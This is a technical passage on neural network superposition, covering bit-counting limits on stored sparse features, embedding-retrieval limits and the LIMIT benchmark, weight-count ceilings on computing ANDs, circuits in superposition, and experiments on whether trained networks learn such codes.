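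Even if a threshold can detect a feature, that may not be enough for the next layer. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that the gap between "on" and "off" readings can be arbitrarily small, so a later layer may be unable to combine two such features.

### The limit from counting bits

No method of reading can recover more information than the vector contains. There are "N choose k" possible sets of k active features, so identifying the right one requires

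log₂(N choose k) ≤ the number of bits in the vector

Identifying which 20 features out of a million are active takes about 338 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, enough to identify a set of about 7,800 active features. Noise probably destroys much of that precision, but even one reliable bit per number would be enough for about 310 features. Both figures are far above the 37 that can be read with a simple threshold.

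The limit depends on precision as well as dimension. As Shi and colleagues note, coordinates with unlimited precision could encode any number of messages in any dimension. If each coordinate carries a fixed number of reliable bits, d must be at least proportional to k ln(N/k) when k is much smaller than N. Sparse recovery therefore comes within a constant factor of the smallest possible d. A threshold also does so on typical sets, as long as ln N is not much larger than ln(N/k), but a linear readout that has to work for every set needs a larger d.

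### A test with document search

Search engines that represent each document by one vector face a similar problem. An embedding model turns every document and query into a unit vector, and the engine returns the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many different combinations of documents such a system can return.

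Suppose that for every set of k documents out of N, some query scores all of them at least 2γ higher than any other document. Take the queries for two different sets, a document that is only in the first set, and one that is only in the second. The first query ranks the first document higher by 2γ, and the second query ranks it lower by 2γ. Since document vectors have length 1, the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1+γ. Comparing volumes gives

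(N choose k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

Another counting limit is that each dimension provides at most log₂ 11 (about 3.5) bits when γ = 0.1. Returning any two out of a million documents therefore requires at least 12 dimensions, and returning any 100 requires at least 425.

The margin γ is essential because without it, four dimensions are enough to return any pair from any number of documents. Suppose each document has a different number t and is represented by the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). The polynomial −(t−a)²(t−b)² is zero at a and b and negative everywhere else, so using its non-constant coefficients as the query ranks those two documents first. With many documents, however, the differences in score become so small that rounding erases them.

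Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?" Each query has two correct documents. These all come from the same set of 46, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs in that set. A smaller version of the test contains only those 46 documents.

| Model | Dimensions | Small version: correct documents in the top 2 | Full version: correct documents in the top 100 |
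|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embed | 3,072 | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embed | 4,096 | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | several vectors per document | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | word matching | 97.8% | 93.6% |

Scores increased with dimension. Promptriever's score on the small version rose from 6.1% at 32 dimensions to 54.3% at 4,096. Weller and colleagues conclude that dimension is a fundamental limit on such models.

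The limit is real, but it does not explain these scores. At γ = 0.1, their theorem requires only nine dimensions for all pairs of 50,000 documents. When they adjusted the vectors directly instead of using a language model, 12 dimensions were enough for the small version. A model trained on the test queries put 98.4% of the correct documents in the top ten with only 32 dimensions, while training on similar queries with different items barely improved the scores.

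The noise calculation supports the same conclusion. Suppose each of the test's 1,850 possible likes has a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, and each document is represented by the sum of the directions for its likes, which number fewer than 50. A query along one of these directions would give a value of about 1 for the two correct documents, and the noise for all the others would be at most 0.11. Nearly every query would return the two correct documents first. However, such a system only matches known items, much as BM25 does, and BM25's score on the small version fell by 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced the items with synonyms.

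Later work also attributes less of the retrieval failure to dimension. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the dimension needed for the best achievable quality grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two studies that trace the failures on LIMIT mainly to other causes, such as problems in learning. It finds that on realistic tests, too, models perform far below what their document vectors would allow.

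### When features are correlated

Real features are not independent, which is a serious objection to the noise calculation. Random errors partly cancel, so 20 of them add up to only about √20 times the size of one. But if all 20 active features had an overlap of +0.025 with an inactive feature, the inactive feature's readout would be 0.5, which is at the threshold. That overlap is not much larger than the typical random overlap of 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

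This problem arises when features that occur together also have similar directions, an arrangement Prieto and colleagues found in their small networks. Correlation between features does not cause it by itself. Vompa's theorem holds for any fixed set of active features, however their strengths depend on one another, as long as the directions are random and independent of the strengths.

A different readout direction can sometimes remove the error. If all features share one direction, the readout can avoid it, as in the example from Garg and colleagues. If features 1 and 2 overlap by 0.5, reading feature 1 along (w₁ − 0.5w₂)/0.75 gives exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. This readout vector is about 15% longer than w₁, so it picks up 15% more noise from unrelated features. At an overlap of 0.97, the noise would be about four times as large as when reading along w₁, so near-duplicates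 remain hard to tell apart.

The error can also be useful, as it was for December and Christmas in Prieto and colleagues' networks. Vompa notes that this does not work for unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July", where the reader has to recover both features without relying on which features usually occur together. But many of the worst sets of active features may never occur in real text, so a network would not need to handle them.

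The limit of 37 is therefore an estimate for unrelated features and could be too high or too low for a real model. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative because nobody has shown that the models' feature directions are spread as evenly as the theorem assumes. Correlation between features also makes their directions harder to find. One open problem Levine lists is determining when a sparse autoencoder recovers the true directions of features that occur together and when it merges them into one.

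## How many features a network can compute with

A readout recovers a feature that an earlier layer stored, but much of a network's work is computing new features from old ones. For example, a network might compute "a French text that mentions a dog" from "is in French" and "mentions a dog". Each new feature needs a direction, and high-dimensional spaces have plenty of those. It also needs weights that determine which old features it depends on, and a layer of width d has only about d² weights.

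### Why every layer has to remove noise

Suppose a layer reads N features from a d-dimensional space and writes each one along a new random direction for the next layer. If k features are active at strength 1, each reading has a typical error of √(k/d), even when its feature is inactive. A purely linear layer writes all N errors along with the k signals. Each reading in the next layer includes a small contribution from each of these, and its typical error is about √(Nk)/d. With 20 active features out of a million in 4,096 dimensions, this step raises the typical error from 0.07 to 1.1, which is larger than the signal.

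The total number of features matters much more for computation than for storage. An inactive feature adds nothing to a stored vector, but the weights that process it still pass on any noise they receive.

A separate neuron for each feature could remove the noise by setting small readings to zero. But if there are far more features than neurons, features have to share neurons. A shared neuron blocks noise only while it is off, meaning its input is below its threshold. Once active features switch it on, it passes on noise along with the signal. Most neurons stay off when few features are active, but when many are active, most neurons are on and the layer behaves almost like a linear one.

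Two neurons can also remove small errors from a feature that is on. The function ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5) turns anything below 0.25 into 0 and anything above 0.75 into 1. A single neuron computing ReLU(2x − 1) also leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, but it doubles any error around 1 at every layer. But the two-neuron version also erases differences in strength, so it suits only features that are either on or off.

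### Computing the AND of every pair

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* studies a simple task in which a layer computes the AND of every pair of N on/off features. The AND is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but with one neuron per pair, a million features would need about 500 billion neurons.

The paper's construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1, and subtracts 1 from the total. A neuron therefore stays off unless at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

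For example, if each of 4,096 neurons connects to each feature with probability 1/16, each feature connects to about 256 neurons, and any two features share about 16. If only features 1 and 2 are active, the neurons they share all output 1, so the readout for that pair is exactly 1. Features 1 and 3 also share about 16 neurons, but only about one of these also connects to feature 2, so the readout for this pair is about 0.06. A neuron shared by features 3 and 4 turns on only if it also connects to both 1 and 2, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening.

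With 20 active features, the same layer fails. A neuron shared by feature 1 and an inactive feature connects to 1.2 of the other 19 active features on average, so the readout for that pair is about 1.2 instead of 0. Fewer connections would reduce these errors, but pairs would also share fewer neurons, and at a connection probability of 1/64, more than a third would share none.

In the paper's proof, every pair of features shares about (log N)⁴ neurons. For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error ε, a width proportional to (log N)⁸/ε² is then enough, so the number of readable ANDs grows faster than any power of the width. The result concerns extremely wide layers, since, as Shi and colleagues point out, (log₂ N)⁸ is already 25 billion for a million features.

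The proof also assumes that each input feature has its own coordinate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, a neuron that sums pN readings has noise of about √(pNk/d). With p near 1/√d, this noise is small only if N is well below d^1.5/k. The required width is therefore about N^(2/3) when k is fixed. The paper's abstract gives the same figure, but one of its theorems gives √N.

The paper builds deeper computations by alternating AND layers with error-correction layers, which return the same features with smaller errors. A network of width d can then imitate a circuit with about d^1.5 gates per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, for nearly all sparse inputs. When d is 4,096, d^1.5 is 262,144. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument for deep circuits is only a proof sketch and that its supporting material is a draft.

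If a layer is wide enough, the AND of any two features can be read from it even when its weights are random. The readout adds the outputs of neurons to which both features contribute with the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. When both features are active, the inputs to the first group vary more than those to the second, and the ReLU turns this extra variation into a higher average output. When only one is active, the two groups have the same average output. Being able to read out a combination of features is therefore weak evidence that training produced that combination or that the network uses it.

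### A ceiling set by the number of weights

In the all-pairs task, much of the computation happens in the readouts. Each of the 500 billion ANDs needs its own readout vector, and the width of the layer does not account for the storage these vectors need. A later layer that uses particular ANDs needs weights to select them.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, include this cost. Their network has to compute a specified list of M ANDs, each assigned to a particular output. A counting argument gives a lower limit on its size:

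1. Fix M pairs of features. There are M! ways to assign their ANDs to the M outputs.
2. Each assignment is a different task. If the two features of one pair are the only active ones, the output that switches on shows where that pair's AND went, so M such inputs reveal the whole assignment.
3. A network that can perform all these tasks needs different weights for each. If its weights contain B bits in total, they have at most 2^B settings.
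4. So B must be at least log₂(M!), which is about M·log₂(M/e), where e is 2.718.

Each computed feature therefore costs roughly log₂ M bits of weights, enough to specify its place in the list.

Allowing errors changes the constant but not the form of the limit. If the network may be wrong on a fraction δ < 1/2 of the M test inputs, Adler and Shavit count only assignments that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2δ of the inputs. The network's answers are then closer to the correct assignment than to any other in the group. The group contains at least ((1−2δ)M)! assignments.

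If a network has a fixed number of d × d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, M is at most of order d²/log d. The table compares the error-free count for a single d × d matrix with the number of directions that greedy selection guarantees.

| Dimension d | Weights in the matrix | Most ANDs, 1 bit per weight | Most ANDs, 16 bits per weight | Directions guaranteed at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
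| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 910,000 | 12 million | 7.1 billion |
| 12,288 | 151 million | 7.1 million | 96 million | 9.1 × 10²⁷ |

A 4,096-dimensional space has room for nearly 600 times as many almost-orthogonal directions as there are features the matrix can compute, even if every bit of every weight is used perfectly. Doubling the dimension roughly quadruples the number of computable features but squares the number of directions.

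The same counting argument applies to a whole model. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, which at 16 bits each could specify at most about 4.2 billion ANDs. That is fewer than the number of almost-orthogonal directions available in its 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches the limit when at most two inputs are active. It computes any list of M ANDs exactly, using √M·log M neurons and M·(log M)² weights, up to constant factors. Inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and the networks can be chained without accumulating errors.

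For features that appear in only a few ANDs, the construction gives each output its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. Both inputs to an AND feed into the same channel, whose neurons turn on only if both inputs are active. Averaging over the channel recovers the result, and another random code stores it for the next layer. The earlier construction gave each input a random set of neurons and reused that set for every pair that includes that input. Adler and Shavit keep this approach for features that appear in many ANDs, because separate channels for all their outputs would interfere too much.

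With k active features, the width the construction requires rises by a factor of about k·2^k·log N, and k·2^k is already about 21 million at k = 20. The lower bound doesn't grow with k, so it doesn't rule out much narrower networks, but the gap between the two bounds is very large.

### What the ceiling assumes

The most important assumption is that the list of features is arbitrary. The limit applies to a network design that can be set to perform any task in a large family, but a single regular task may need much less. For example, a short program could generate the random weights that make all pairwise ANDs readable, so the limit doesn't apply to that task. But a network that stores unrelated facts has to record which answer belongs to which question.

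Real facts are often related. *Rotations in Superposition* gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model could use the same neurons for both facts, as parts of one larger circuit for sequences that end in "Paris". Such a model could appear to have far more separate abilities than it has independent computations.

If the network only has to compute the right set of ANDs, in any order, the number of tasks is the number of ways to choose M pairs from all N(N−1)/2. For a million input features and 16 bits per weight, this raises the ceiling in 4,096 dimensions only from 12 million ANDs to about 16 million. If the network may also make errors, Adler and Shavit prove only that the number of bits must grow in proportion to M.

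Precision matters more, because the counting argument's limit on the number of features is nearly proportional to the number of usable bits per weight. As with storage, the argument gives no limit if precision is unlimited.

### Whole circuits in superposition

More layers provide more weights, but errors can build up from one layer to the next. In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, extended the theory from single ANDs to small networks with several layers, which they called circuits. They packed many circuits into one large network by copying each circuit neuron onto several of the large network's neurons, which other circuits also used. Averaging over the copies recovers the original value, as long as few circuits are active. They concluded that the number of circuits can grow with the large network's number of weights instead of its number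 of neurons.

Their error calculation was wrong for more than one layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects it with a different arrangement, in which neurons from two different circuits share at most one neuron of the large network. Suppose there are T circuits, each c neurons wide, and k of them are active. Signals from the active circuits leak into inactive ones, and the weights of the inactive circuits send this noise back into the active ones at the next layer. For errors to stay small in every circuit on every input, T can be at most about

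d² / (k²c²)

ignoring logarithms. With d = 4,096, c = 4 and k = 3, this is about 117,000 circuits. The same post's formula for storage alone allows about 10¹⁸ sets of four features.

This noise first reaches the active circuits at the second layer. In the first layer, the designer or the training process can place the inputs to avoid it. An experiment with only one layer of computation can therefore miss the main difficulty.

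*Rotations in Superposition* tested the construction with hand-written weights. Each circuit had four neurons per layer and six layers, and rotated a two-dimensional vector by an angle specific to that circuit if a separate signal was on. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer, so d²/c² was 62,500, but even 500 circuits were hard to fit. Failures usually began when noise switched on a circuit that should have been off, and that circuit then added noise to the others.

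A co-author of the post wrote in the comments that the construction works when Tc²/d² is below 0.004. For this network, that means 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing. If the same threshold held at a width of 4,096, about 4,200 circuits would fit, four times as many as without sharing. The advantage of superposition would then grow in proportion to the width.

### Whether training finds such schemes

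Small networks sometimes learn to share neurons between computations. Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute values of sparse features. Where a neuron wrongly excited an unrelated output, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU removed the negative value. Adler, Shavit and Alistarh later found output channels in two-layer networks trained on lists of ANDs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied the all-pairs task and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse connections in the hand-built version. It limited neurons but allowed plenty of weights, so it did not come near the theoretical limits.

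The neurons in a network trained by Braun and colleagues seemed to compute more than one function each, but the network's low loss turned out to have another cause. The network had 50 neurons and was trained to compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than it would have been if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to mixing between the network's inputs. The network stored the 100 features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and the overlaps between those directions slightly mixed the features that a residual connection passed on. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting this mixing, without computing any extra ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.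 A network trained with mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without mixing.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then changed the loss. With squared error and no mixing, the network again learned only half the features. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that handles only half of them. Higher powers give large errors more weight. Ten errors of 0.1 and one error of 0.3 add about the same amount to the loss when squared, but at the fourth power the single large error adds eight times as much as the ten small ones combined.

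The trained network resembled the random construction for ANDs. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons made the second feature the strongest output in every pair tested. A hand-designed code with three adjustable numbers came within 12% of the trained network's loss. But only two features were active at a time on average, and the network had a single layer of computation, so noise returning from inactive circuits was not a problem.

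In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks. They calculated the largest number of features that could be active at once with some linear readout and threshold still guaranteed to identify every feature. As width increased, this limit rose with fourth-power loss, to about 10.5 at width 400, but fell to 1 with squared loss. The limit is for the worst combination of feature strengths, so readouts could still work on most inputs that exceed it. Language models are trained with neither loss, so it is unclear which behaviour to expect from them.

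Noise may also lead networks to form sparse connections. *Circuits in Superposition 2* reports preliminary experiments in which networks with one layer of computation connected their circuits sparsely to neurons only after the experimenter added noise to the inputs to imitate the effect of earlier layers.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to the internal vectors of the smallest GPT-2 model often barely affect its output. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* treats this as weak evidence of error correction, which networks need if they compute in superposition over many layers.

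Bushnaq has also started to split the weights of models such as the smallest GPT-2 into independent pieces. In very early results, he rarely finds more pieces than there are neurons in a layer. He expects wider models to have more pieces per neuron, but doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight.
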